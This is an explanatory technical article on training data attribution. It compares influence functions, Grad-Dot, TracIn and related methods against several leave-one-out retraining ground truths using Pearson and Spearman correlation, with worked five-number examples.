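# How well cheap training data attribution agrees with retraining, measured by Pearson and Spearman correlation

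## What is compared: the effect of removing an example, and cheap estimates of it

Training data attribution estimates how much each example in a model's training set affected the model's behaviour on a particular input. People use it to find mislabelled data, explain individual mistakes, and trace a language model's answers back to the documents behind them. The direct method is to remove an example, retrain the model and measure what changed. Retraining takes a lot of compute, so researchers rely on faster formulas, most of which use gradients. They judge a formula by how well its estimates correlate with the results of actual retraining.

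In the 1970s and 1980s, statisticians, Cook among the first, studied how removing one data point changes a regression, sometimes on datasets of only 24 points. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied the method to modern classifiers. They tested it, as many later papers do, by plotting the predicted change in a model's error against the actual change after retraining.

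### Examples, losses, gradients and the Hessian

A model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters and written together as $\theta$. Training chooses these numbers using $n$ training examples $z_1, \dots, z_n$, such as labeled images or passages of text. The loss $L(z, \theta)$ measures how badly the model with parameters $\theta$ does on example $z$, and training looks for parameters that make the average loss over the training set small. The query, $q$, is the example whose loss someone wants to explain. It is usually a test example, but it can also be a training example.

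The gradient $\nabla L(z, \theta)$ has one entry per parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss on $z$ changes as that parameter increases. A training step moves the parameters slightly against the gradient to reduce the loss. The dot product of two gradients is the sum of the products of their matching entries. It is positive when training steps on the two examples would move the parameters in broadly the same direction.

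The Hessian, $H$, is a square table of second derivatives of the average training loss, with one row and one column per parameter. It describes curvature, which is how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move. Koh and Liang describe its inverse as a measure of the "resistance" of the other training examples. A small shift in a direction of high curvature greatly increases the loss on those examples, so one example can move the parameters far only in flat directions.

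### The leave-one-out effect and its price

Let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters after training on all $n$ examples and $\hat\theta_{-j}$ the parameters after training on all of them except $z_j$. The leave-one-out effect of example $j$ on the query is

$$\tau_j(q) = L(q, \hat\theta_{-j}) - L(q, \hat\theta).$$

The value is positive if removing the example raised the query's loss, which means the example had been helping, and negative if the example had been hurting.

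One retraining without example $j$ gives the effect of that example on every query, because the new model can run on any number of queries. Measuring the effects of all $n$ examples therefore takes $n$ retrainings on top of the original one, whatever the number of queries. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, cut the training set of a digit-recognition task to 150 images so that they could measure the effect for every pair of training and test examples. With 900 test images, that made 135,000 pairs. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *dattri*, a software library for attribution methods, trained 5,000 models to cover 5,000 training examples, and then another 5,000 for a second model type. Both types of model were tiny, one with 7,840 parameters and one with about 110,000.

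Here, "retraining" means training to the minimum of the loss on the remaining examples. The word can also mean other procedures, and the next section discusses the choice among them.

### The influence function

An influence function estimates the leave-one-out effect without retraining. Koh and Liang derive it by first changing an example's weight slightly instead of deleting the example. Every example has weight $1/n$ in the average loss $R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i L(z_i, \theta)$. Adding a small weight $\epsilon$ to example $j$ gives the new objective $R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z_j, \theta)$, which is minimised by the parameters $\hat\theta_\epsilon$. The next step is to calculate how far $\hat\theta_\epsilon$ is from the parameters that minimise $R(\theta)$.

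1. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so $\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon \nabla L(z_j, \hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0$.
2. Write $\Delta = \hat\theta_\epsilon - \hat\theta$ for the movement. The original parameters were also at a minimum, where $\nabla R(\hat\theta) = 0$, so for a small movement the first term is about $H\Delta$. The second term is about $\epsilon \nabla L(z_j, \hat\theta)$; the error in that replacement is a product of two small quantities, and the derivation drops it.
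3. This leaves $H\Delta \approx -\epsilon \nabla L(z_j, \hat\theta)$, and hence $\Delta \approx -\epsilon H^{-1} \nabla L(z_j, \hat\theta)$.
4. Moving the parameters by $\Delta$ changes the query's loss by about $\nabla L(q, \hat\theta)^\top \Delta$.

Putting the last two lines together, the extra weight changes the query's loss by

$$L(q, \hat\theta_\epsilon) - L(q, \hat\theta) \approx -\epsilon \, \nabla L(q, \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z_j, \hat\theta).$$

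Deleting the example takes its weight from $1/n$ down to zero, which is the same as setting $\epsilon = -1/n$. The two minus signs cancel, and the estimate of the leave-one-out effect is

$$\hat\tau_j(q) = \frac{1}{n} \nabla L(q, \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z_j, \hat\theta).$$

The formula requires a loss with second derivatives, a strictly convex training objective (one with a single minimum) and parameters at that minimum. Neural networks rarely meet any of these conditions in full. Their training usually stops before a minimum, where the Hessian $H$ may have no inverse or the objective may curve downwards in some directions. The usual fix is damping, which adds a small constant $\lambda$ to the diagonal of $H$ before inverting it. Koh and Liang used $\lambda = 0.01$ on a small convolutional network that had not converged after 500,000 training steps.

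$H$ is also too large to invert directly, since a model with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries. Instead, one approximates the product $H^{-1}\nabla L(q, \hat\theta)$ once for each query and takes its dot product with the gradient of each training example. This takes less computation than retraining because the slow step, approximating the product, isn't repeated for every training example.

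### Grad-Dot, Grad-Cos and TracIn

Dropping the Hessian altogether is cheaper still. The simplest justification comes from a single training step. If the model takes one step of size $\eta$ on example $j$, its parameters change by $-\eta \nabla L(z_j, \theta)$, and the query's loss changes by about $-\eta \nabla L(z_j, \theta) \cdot \nabla L(q, \theta)$. A positive dot product therefore means that a step on the example lowers the query's loss. Grad-Dot is this dot product at the final model, and Grad-Cos is the same thing after dividing each gradient by its length:

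$$\text{Grad-Dot} = \nabla L(z_j, \hat\theta) \cdot \nabla L(q, \hat\theta), \qquad \text{Grad-Cos} = \frac{\nabla L(z_j, \hat\theta) \cdot \nabla L(q, \hat\theta)}{\|\nabla L(z_j, \hat\theta)\| \, \|\nabla L(q, \hat\theta)\|}.$$

Grad-Cos always lies between -1 and 1. It ignores the length of the training example's gradient, so an example that the model predicts badly gets no more weight than one it has already learned. Deng and colleagues point out that the Grad-Cos of any example with itself is 1, so it can't be used to find mislabelled data by measuring each example's influence on itself.

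Both measures come from *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* (Charpiat, Girard and colleagues, 2021), which used them for a slightly different purpose, to measure how similarly a network treats two inputs. The paper uses gradients of the network's output instead of the loss because, with noisy labels, the loss gradient points in random directions once training has converged. Nguyen and colleagues use the loss for both the query and the training example. Deng and colleagues use the output for the query and the loss for the training example. Comparing two papers' "Grad-Dot" results therefore requires checking which gradients each paper used.

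Apart from the factor $1/n$, Grad-Dot is the influence function with $H$ replaced by the identity matrix, which treats the loss as curving equally in every direction. Koh and Liang show that this can change whether a training example appears helpful or harmful. They trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and looked at a test image of a 7. Without the Hessian, every training image of a 7 appeared helpful and every 1 harmful. This happened because pixel values are never negative, so the dot product of two images cannot be negative either, and the label alone determines the sign. When they included the Hessian, many of the training 7s turned out to be harmful.

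TracIn applies the one-step argument to the whole of training. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, start from an ideal version: whenever training uses example $j$, record how much the query's loss drops in that step, and add up the drops. If each step uses one example, the totals for all training examples sum exactly to the query's fall in loss from the start of training to the end. Replaying every step is impractical, so the working version uses $k$ checkpoints $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_k$, which are copies of the parameters saved during training, and the step sizes $\eta_i$ in force at the time:

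$$\text{TracIn} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i \, \nabla L(z_j, \theta_i) \cdot \nabla L(q, \theta_i).$$

The first-order approximation inside this sum looks sound, at least on small problems. On a digit classifier with 240,000 parameters, the dot-product prediction for a training step had a Pearson correlation of 0.978 with the actual change in the query's loss at that step. However, that figure compares TracIn with its own definition, not with the effect of removing an example. If the training set contains two identical copies of an influential example, deleting one may change almost nothing because the other remains. Each copy then has a leave-one-out effect near zero, but TracIn gives credit to both. Garima and colleagues count this as an advantage of TracIn, and for some purposes it is, but it also means that TracIn can match its own definition perfectly and still correlate poorly with leave-one-out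 retraining.

Three other names turn up in most recent comparisons, including that of Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*:

- TRAK, from Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, treats the network as a linear model in its own gradients, shrinks those gradients by random projection, applies a standard leave-one-out formula for logistic regression, and averages over several trained models.
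- EK-FAC is a fast approximation to the inverse-Hessian product, which Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used to compute influence functions for language models of up to 52 billion parameters.
- SOURCE, from *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), approximates the derivative of the final parameters through the entire training run, by cutting the run into segments and treating gradients and curvature as steady within each.

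### Pearson and Spearman correlation

Suppose there are $m$ pairs of a training example and a query, with true effects $a_1, \dots, a_m$ from retraining and estimates $b_1, \dots, b_m$ from one of the formulas above. The Pearson correlation is the covariance of the two lists divided by the square root of the product of their variances:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(b_i - \bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2 \, \sum_i (b_i - \bar b)^2}},$$

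where $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the means. It reaches 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line and -1 when they lie on a falling one. Multiplying all the estimates by the same positive constant, or adding the same constant to each, leaves it unchanged. This is why papers can drop the factor $1/n$ from the influence function without harm, as long as the training set stays the same size.

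For the Spearman correlation, replace each value by its rank in its own list and compute the Pearson correlation of the ranks. If no two values tie, the result simplifies to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2 - 1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of pair $i$. Spearman correlation depends only on order, so any rescaling that preserves the order, however uneven, leaves it alone.

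Papers differ in whether they report Pearson or Spearman correlation. Deng and colleagues define their leave-one-out correlation as Pearson. Park and colleagues use Spearman for their linear datamodeling score, which tests predictions for random subsets of the training data instead of single removals. Nguyen and colleagues report both.

### Five numbers, worked in full

The smallest useful model has one parameter, $\theta$, and always predicts $\theta$. Its training data are the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and its loss is $L(z, \theta) = \frac{1}{2}(z - \theta)^2$. The mean minimises the average loss, so $\hat\theta = 20/5 = 4$. For a query of 3, the loss is $\frac{1}{2}(3 - 4)^2 = 0.5$.

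Retraining here only requires taking the mean of the four remaining numbers. Without the 1, the mean is $19/4 = 4.75$, the query's loss is $\frac{1}{2}(1.75)^2 = 1.531$, and the leave-one-out effect is $1.531 - 0.5 = 1.031$. The same calculation gives the other four effects.

The influence estimate uses two gradients and a Hessian. The gradient of the loss is $\theta - z$. At $\hat\theta = 4$, it equals 1 for the query and $4 - z_j$ for training example $j$. The second derivative of the loss is 1 everywhere, so the Hessian is $H = 1$. With $n = 5$, the estimated effect of removing example $j$ is $\frac{1}{5} \times 1 \times (4 - z_j)$.

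| Example removed | Mean of the rest | Query's loss | True effect | Example's gradient | Influence estimate | Rank, true | Rank, estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.75 | 1.531 | 1.031 | 3 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.125 | 0.625 | 2 | 0.4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4.25 | 0.781 | 0.281 | 1 | 0.2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.125 | -0.375 | -6 | -1.2 | 5 | 5 |

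The ranks agree in every row, so all the differences $d_i$ are zero and the Spearman correlation is exactly 1.

For Pearson, the true effects have a mean of 0.3125 and the estimates a mean of 0. Subtracting 0.3125 from the true effects gives 0.719, 0.313, -0.031, -0.313 and -0.688. Multiplying these by the estimates gives 0.431, 0.125, -0.006, 0 and 0.825, which add up to 1.375. The squared deviations sum to 1.186 for the true effects and to 2.000 for the estimates. So

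$$r = \frac{1.375}{\sqrt{1.186 \times 2.000}} = \frac{1.375}{1.540} = 0.89.$$

The estimates put the removals in the right order, but their sizes are wrong, some of them badly. The estimate for removing the 10 is more than three times too large. It would take the query's loss from 0.5 to -0.7, but a squared error can't be negative. The estimate for removing the 1 is too small, at little more than half the true effect.

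Removing an example with gradient $g = 4 - z_j$ moves the mean by $g/4$, so the true effect on the loss is $g/4 + g^2/32$. The influence function predicts $g/5$. Dividing by 5 instead of 4 rescales every estimate equally, which changes neither coefficient. The missing $g^2/32$ lowers Pearson to 0.89. It leaves Spearman unaffected partly by luck. If the data had included another number strictly between 6 and 10, with the mean still at 4, the estimates would have ranked the examples incorrectly.

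### Which way the sign runs

Multiplying every estimate in the table by -1 changes the Spearman correlation from 1 to -1 and the Pearson correlation from 0.89 to -0.89, though the estimates carry the same information. This sign error is easy to make with influence functions, because removing an example and increasing its weight have opposite effects, and papers differ on which of the two a score describes.

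Koh and Liang define influence as the effect of adding weight to a training example. An example that helps the query has a negative influence, because adding weight to it lowers the loss, but a positive leave-one-out effect, because removing it raises the loss. They therefore multiply the influence by $-1/n$ before comparing the two. Without this step, a correct method would produce a strong negative correlation.

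Nguyen and colleagues define the leave-one-out effect as above, but they approximate it with an influence function written as $-\nabla L(q)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z_j)$. By Koh and Liang's rule, this expression approximates the effect of adding weight to the example, so its sign is opposite to that of the leave-one-out effect. In Nguyen and colleagues' digit experiment, the influence function correlated negatively with Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos, which they attribute to the minus sign. Deng and colleagues write the same formula with a plus sign. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), which studies language tasks, reverses the sign of the influence to get its score, so a positive score means that the model should lose confidence when the example is removed.

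| Score | A positive value means | Sign for a helpful example |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | removal raises the query's loss | positive |
| Influence as Koh and Liang define it | extra weight raises the query's loss | negative |
| The same, times $-1/n$ | removal raises the query's loss | positive |
| Influence as Nguyen and colleagues write it | extra weight raises the query's loss | negative |
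| Influence as Deng and colleagues write it | removal raises the query's loss | positive |
| Grad-Dot, Grad-Cos and TracIn, with loss gradients | a step on the example lowers the query's loss | positive |

The choice of quantity measured on the query can also flip the sign. TRAK uses a model output that rises as the model becomes more confident in the right answer, whereas a loss falls. Its scores estimate the output with the example minus the output without it, so a helpful example again gets a positive score, but only because the change of quantity and the change in the order of subtraction cancel out. It is safest to write down what a positive number means on each side before computing any correlation. Reversing the sign afterwards because the correlation came out negative would make a method that ranks examples backwards look successful.

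TracIn can be such a method with the five numbers, if training starts with the parameter at 0 and TracIn uses checkpoints from the start and end of training with equal step sizes. At the start the query's gradient is -3 and each example's gradient is $-z_j$, so the dot products are 3, 6, 9, 12 and 30. At the end they are 3, 2, 1, 0 and -6. The sums are 6, 8, 10, 12 and 24, exactly the reverse of the leave-one-out order. The Spearman correlation is -1 and the Pearson correlation is -0.89, the same as for the flipped influence function, although here every sign is correct. The order is reversed because the 10 did more than any other example to raise the prediction towards 3 early in training, but by the end the prediction was too high and removing the 10 would improve it most.

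## Choosing the ground truth

The leave-one-out effect has a single value for each pair only if training always ends at the same minimum. Two training runs of a neural network on the same data usually end with different parameters, so "retraining without the example" can mean several procedures. The same estimates can correlate at 0.98 with the results of one procedure and near zero with those of another. The compute required also varies, from one gradient step per example to thousands of training runs.

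### Retraining from scratch

The most literal method is to delete the example, retrain from scratch with new initial weights, and measure the query's loss. This shows what the training procedure would have produced without the example, which is what someone needs to know when deciding whether a document is worth paying for.

A strictly convex objective has only one minimum, so retraining gives the same result from any starting point, and influence functions usually come close to that result. With a neural network, each run is one draw from a distribution of possible models, as *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) describes. A single retraining therefore mixes the effect of removing an example with random variation between runs. Averaging over $s$ seeds reduces this variation, but removing $k$ examples one at a time then takes $s(k+1)$ runs, including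 those on the full dataset. For 100 examples and 20 seeds, that is 2,020 runs. Attribution methods that also average over several trained models, such as TRAK, should agree best with this averaged ground truth.

### Retraining with a shared seed

Using the same initial weights and batch order for the runs with and without an example seems to remove random variation without averaging. This takes only $k+1$ runs and shows how one particular run would have gone without the example. The natural attribution methods to compare with this ground truth are unrolled differentiation, which computes the exact derivative through the training run, and SOURCE, which approximates that derivative.

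The two runs can diverge even if they share a seed. Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that training can be chaotic, so a tiny change can move the parameters to a distant region of parameter space. Deleting an example also changes the batches. If a shuffled list is split into batches of 32, deleting the fifth example moves the 33rd into the first batch and changes every later batch too. Keeping the example in its batch and setting its gradient to zero avoids this shift, but the runs can still diverge if training is chaotic.

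### Further training from the final model

Anyone who downloads a finished model usually cannot repeat its training. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, propose a ground truth for this situation. Since the past contribution of an example is out of reach, they measure how sensitive the finished model is to it. They train the model further without the example, train it further on the full dataset as a control, and compare:

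$$a_j = \mathbb{E}_\xi\left[L\big(q, \theta^f + \Delta\theta(D_{-j}, \xi)\big) - L\big(q, \theta^f + \Delta\theta(D, \xi)\big)\right].$$

Here $\theta^f$ are the final parameters, $\Delta\theta$ is the change from further training, $D$ is the training set, $D_{-j}$ is $D$ without example $j$, and $\xi$ is the random order of the examples. The control matters because a model that is not fully trained keeps changing even when no example is removed. Averaging over $\xi$ removes the effect of any one order.

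Wei and colleagues depart from the formula in two ways in their experiments. For the main results, they subtract the mean over all the leave-one-out runs instead of the full-data control, because on some datasets the control left a bias that varied from epoch to epoch (an epoch is one pass through the data). They also subtract the example's loss, scaled by $1/n$, from the loss of every batch instead of deleting the example, so the removal no longer depends on which batch the example lands in.

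The experiments used small networks on four tabular datasets, a ResNet-9 image classifier on CIFAR-10, and a BERT language model on SST-2, a sentiment task. Removing 100 examples one at a time from each tabular dataset, with 100 seeds per removal, took 10,000 additional training runs per dataset. CIFAR-10 and SST-2 each took 5,000 additional runs, because only 50 examples were removed from each.

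For each query they compared the vector of effects with the vector of estimates by cosine similarity, which they call more demanding than Pearson correlation. The reason is visible in the algebra. Subtracting the mean over the leave-one-out runs makes the effects for a query sum to zero, so

$$\text{cosine} = r \times \frac{\|b - \bar b\|}{\|b\|},$$

where $r$ is the Pearson correlation and $b$ the list of estimates. The fraction is never above 1, so the cosine can understate the Pearson correlation but never exceed it in size.

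Grad-Dot started among the best methods and got worse as further training went on. Grad-Cos followed the same pattern, generally with lower similarity. Influence functions computed with two iterative solvers, conjugate gradients and LiSSA, held steady or improved, but never reached the early peak of the first-order methods. DataInf, which approximates the inverse Hessian by averaging many easily computed inverses, behaved like Grad-Dot, and the cosine between the two was typically above 0.95. A version of TRAK limited to one model did poorly. On CIFAR-10 and SST-2 all the similarities were much lower, and Wei and colleagues concede that the gradient methods may not resemble further training there at all.

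A short derivation explains Grad-Dot's early lead. Suppose further training moves the parameters so little that the loss is approximately linear, and a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\Delta\theta\|^2$ limits the movement. Training on the full dataset then moves the parameters by $-\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_i \nabla L(z_i, \theta^f)$. Leaving out example $j$ removes one term from the sum, so the final parameters differ by $\frac{1}{\lambda}\nabla L(z_j, \theta^f)$. The dot product of this difference with the query's gradient is Grad-Dot, up to the factor $1/\lambda$. The argument weakens as the parameters move further, because curvature matters more.

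The amount of further training therefore affects which method looks best, and Wei and colleagues leave the right amount as an open question. Averaging over more seeds also increased similarity in every case, with most of the gain coming from the first 10 or 20.

### One additional step on the example

Further training can shrink to a single step on one example. The ground truth is then the fall in the query's loss,

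$$L(q, \hat\theta) - L\big(q, \hat\theta - \eta \nabla L(z_j, \hat\theta)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Nguyen and colleagues use an additional step of this kind. It needs no retraining, only one gradient step per example and one evaluation per query, and for a given final model it involves no seed. It shows whether seeing the example once more would help the query now.

The one-step argument for Grad-Dot is based on this quantity. In the five-number model, where the influence function and Grad-Dot differ only by a constant factor, a step of size $\eta = 0.1$ on each example lowers the query's loss by 0.255, 0.180, 0.095, 0 and -0.780. The Grad-Dot values have a Pearson correlation of 0.996 with these changes and 0.89 with the leave-one-out effects. The correlation with the one-step changes approaches 1 as the step shrinks, so a high value mostly confirms that the code is correct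 and the step is small.

### The proximal Bregman response function

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) studied why influence functions disagree with retraining in neural networks. They broke the difference between the two into five steps and measured how much each step changed the network's outputs.

1. The warm-start gap comes from starting at the trained parameters $\theta^s$ instead of the original initial weights. A network with more parameters than examples has many minima, and the starting point affects which one training finds.
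2. The proximity gap comes from a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta - \theta^s\|^2$ on moving away from the trained parameters. Damping in the influence function has the same effect.
3. The non-convergence gap comes from replacing the training loss with a penalty on changing the network's existing outputs. Without this change, an unfinished network would go on learning from the other examples.
4. The linearization error comes from treating the network as linear in its parameters and the loss as quadratic.
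5. The solver error comes from computing the inverse-Hessian product only approximately.

The first three changes lead to a new ground truth, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Its parameters minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n D_i\big(f(x_i, \theta), f(x_i, \theta^s)\big) - \frac{1}{n}L(z_j, \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta - \theta^s\|^2,$$

where $f(x_i, \theta)$ is the network's output on input $x_i$. The Bregman divergence $D_i$ measures how far an output $y$ has moved from the old output $y^s$:

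$$D_i(y, y^s) = \ell_i(y) - \ell_i(y^s) - \nabla \ell_i(y^s)^\top (y - y^s),$$

with $\ell_i(y)$ the loss on example $i$ when the output is $y$. For the squared error $\frac{1}{2}(y - t)^2$ this reduces to $\frac{1}{2}(y - y^s)^2$, and the true label $t$ drops out. The network trains to reproduce its own predictions while the middle term pushes up the loss on example $j$.

In the five-number model, with $\lambda = 0$, the minimum satisfies $(\theta - 4) - \frac{1}{5}(\theta - z_j) = 0$, so $\theta = 5 - z_j/4$. This is the mean of the other four numbers, which is also the result of leave-one-out retraining. The two results differ only when training hasn't converged, the objective has several minima, or $\lambda$ is above zero.

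Bae and colleagues removed 20 random training examples, one at a time, for each of a range of models. Their cold-start retraining started from the original initial weights and used the original batch order for the length of the original run, so it is shared-seed retraining. Computing the PBRF took one run per removed example, each half as long as the original training. The gaps below are average distances between outputs on the training set.

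| Model and data | Warm-start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearization | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Cancer | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Two-layer network, Concrete | 0.079 | 0.002 | 0.082 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Two-layer network, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST digits | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
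| Autoencoder, MNIST digits | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| Transformer, Penn Treebank text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

Nearly all of the discrepancy between influence functions and retraining is between retraining and the PBRF. The transformer fits this pattern least well, with a linearization error about a sixth of its proximity gap. More weight decay (a penalty on large weights) reduced the overall discrepancy, and longer training reduced the non-convergence gap. More damping reduced the last two errors but widened the proximity gap.

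Output distances are a poor guide to correlation, because a large shift common to every removal would affect the distances but not the correlation for a query. Bae and colleagues therefore also correlated the influence estimates with the changes in test loss, for networks trained on a tenth of the MNIST dataset.

| Network | Pearson, PBRF | Pearson, warm start | Pearson, cold start | Spearman, PBRF | Spearman, warm start | Spearman, cold start |
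|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network | 0.98 | 0.22 | -0.55 | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| LeNet | 0.93 | 0.32 | -0.19 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| AlexNet | 0.99 | 0.51 | -0.16 | 0.99 | 0.58 | -0.08 |
| VGG13 | 0.98 | -0.28 | 0.45 | 0.77 | -0.51 | -0.07 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.76 | 0.09 | -0.06 |

The difference between the PBRF and the other two is too large to be chance, but the individual retraining figures are not very reliable. With 20 independent removals and no true correlation, sample correlations would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.23. A repeat of the comparison for the two-layer network, in the paper's appendix, also gives a cold-start Pearson correlation of -0.10, compared with -0.55 in the main text.

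Much of the mismatch between warm-start retraining and influence estimates in these small networks came from unfinished training, which a control run can partly correct for without a special objective. Bae and colleagues continued training the network both with and without the example, then added the difference in parameters to the original parameters. On FashionMNIST, this raised the Pearson correlation with influence estimates from 0.05 for plain warm-start retraining to 0.69, compared with 0.91 for the PBRF. On Energy, a regression task, the correlation rose from 0.44 to 0.92, compared with 0.95 for the PBRF.

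Grosse and colleagues later adopted the PBRF as the quantity their influence functions approximate in language models, and *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) uses it as the reference for the effect of removing groups of examples.

### Random subsets and the linear datamodeling score

Retraining after each single removal takes a lot of compute on large datasets, which is one reason Park and colleagues proposed the linear datamodeling score (LDS). It tests whether a method's scores predict what happens when a large random part of the data is missing. For a query $q$ and a method that gives example $j$ the score $\tau_j$, the calculation is as follows.

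1. Draw $m$ random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$ of the training set, each with $\alpha n$ examples for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its output on the query, $f(q, \theta(S_i))$.
3. Predict each output by adding up the scores of the examples in the subset: $g(S_i) = \sum_{j \in S_i} \tau_j$.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the $m$ outputs and the $m$ predictions.
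5. Repeat for every query and average the correlations.

The five-number model illustrates the addition. The influence estimates for the examples 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 are 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0 and -1.2. A positive estimate marks a helpful example, so the output must be a quantity that rises as the model improves, such as the negative of the query's loss. We use five of the ten possible subsets of three examples.

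| Subset | Sum of scores | Mean | Minus the loss | Rank, predicted | Rank, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.2 | 2 | -0.500 | 1 | 2 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 0.4 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.6 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 10 | 0.6 + 0.4 - 1.2 = -0.2 | 4.33 | -0.889 | 3 | 3 |
| 1, 3, 10 | 0.6 + 0.2 - 1.2 = -0.4 | 4.67 | -1.389 | 4 | 4 |
| 3, 4, 10 | 0.2 + 0 - 1.2 = -1.0 | 5.67 | -3.556 | 5 | 5 |

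Two pairs of ranks differ by 1, so the Spearman correlation is $1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{5 \times 24} = 0.9$. The same estimates had a correlation of 1 with the effects of single removals. The error comes from adding the estimates together, because each small number lowers the prediction towards 3 when the others stay in place, but 1, 2 and 3 on their own pull it below 3.

Adding the scores of the kept examples gives the same ranking as subtracting the scores of the dropped ones, because the total over the whole training set is fixed. Adding a constant to every score for a query doesn't change the ranking either, because all subsets have the same size.

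The LDS can also lead to the opposite conclusion from leave-one-out retraining, for example when the training set contains two copies of an influential example. Removing one copy changes the output little because the other remains, but random halves of the data omit both about a quarter of the time, and then the output changes. TracIn credits both copies, so it scores worse against leave-one-out retraining and better on the LDS.

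This ground truth takes $m$ training runs, or $ms$ with $s$ seeds per subset, regardless of the number of examples and queries. The fraction $\alpha$ also matters. Mlodozeniec and colleagues used 20 subsets with a tenth of the data removed and 50 seeds per subset. They report that Park and colleagues used 100 subsets with half the data removed. Removing half the data is a severe test for an influence function, which extrapolates from a tiny change in an example's weight. Bae and colleagues found that the linearization error rose sharply as they removed more examples.

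Regressing on this ground truth gives the scores that fit it best. The datamodel method does this by training models on many random subsets and fitting one coefficient per training example to their outputs. Park and colleagues treat the method as an oracle, but it requires training thousands of models.

### The distribution of outcomes over seeds

Mlodozeniec and colleagues include the randomness of training in what attribution should predict. They compare the distributions of a model's output over seeds with and without a training example. The comparison can use the difference in means, the difference in variances, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If the output is the loss, the difference in means is the leave-one-out effect averaged over seeds, apart from the sign. The LDS also tests the ranking of means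 if one averages the outputs for each subset over seeds.

The choice of comparison changes which data look important. Of the 10% of random subsets with the largest effect on the mean, 47% on Concrete and 54% on MNIST were also in the top 10% by Wasserstein distance. Only 8% and 11% were also in the top 10% by change in variance.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that an influence function in a neural network estimates how to turn a sample from one distribution of trained models into an approximate sample from another, whereas the usual derivation predicts where a single minimum moves. Shifting the final parameters of a model trained on the full dataset by $\frac{1}{n}H^{+}\nabla L(z_j, \hat\theta)$ gives an approximate sample from the models that training without $z_j$ would produce. Here $H^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of the Hessian, which inverts it along curved directions and ignores flat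 ones. Repeating the shift over many seeds approximates the distribution of retrained models, though no shifted model needs to match any particular retrained one.

Their main argument starts from unrolled differentiation. Let $r_t$ be the rate at which the parameters at step $t$ change as the weight of example $j$ falls. Differentiating one training step on a batch of size $B$ gives

$$r_{t+1} = r_t - \eta_t\left(H_t r_t - \frac{1}{B}\,\mathbf{1}[j \in \text{batch}]\,\nabla L(z_j, \theta_t)\right),$$

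where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the loss on the batch and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the example is in the batch and 0 otherwise. Averaged over random batches, the bracket is $H r_t - \frac{1}{n}\nabla L(z_j, \theta_t)$. When $H$ is invertible, this is zero at $r = \frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\nabla L(z_j, \theta_t)$, the shift that the influence function predicts. The full theorem proves convergence to the influence function, up to a component in the flat directions. It requires shrinking step sizes and a run that settles at a local minimum, along with several technical conditions, but not a convex objective.

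A second theorem gives a similar result. It assumes that the final parameters follow a Boltzmann distribution, in which low-loss parameters are more probable. In the limit where this distribution concentrates on the global minima, the influence function gives the best small shift from the old distribution to the new one.

On the Concrete task, predictions from influence functions and unrolled differentiation reached a correlation of about 0.9 with each other late in training. This supports the theorem but doesn't test either method against retraining. The comparison with actual retraining used unrolled differentiation, a small network and one query. The correlation was close to zero across single runs, but the correlation between mean predictions and mean retrained outputs approached 0.9 once the number of seeds reached the hundreds, even though the original and retrained models had independent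 seeds. In these settings, only unrolled differentiation captured changes in variance.

### The right question or the easier one

Bae and colleagues argue that influence functions can match retraining poorly and still be useful, because many of their uses don't depend on what exact retraining would do. They gave random labels to a tenth of the examples in a subset of MNIST, then ranked all examples by the PBRF effect of each on its own loss. The top 20% contained over 80% of the mislabelled examples. A ground truth close to the estimate also lets developers check whether a better solver has made the estimate more accurate.

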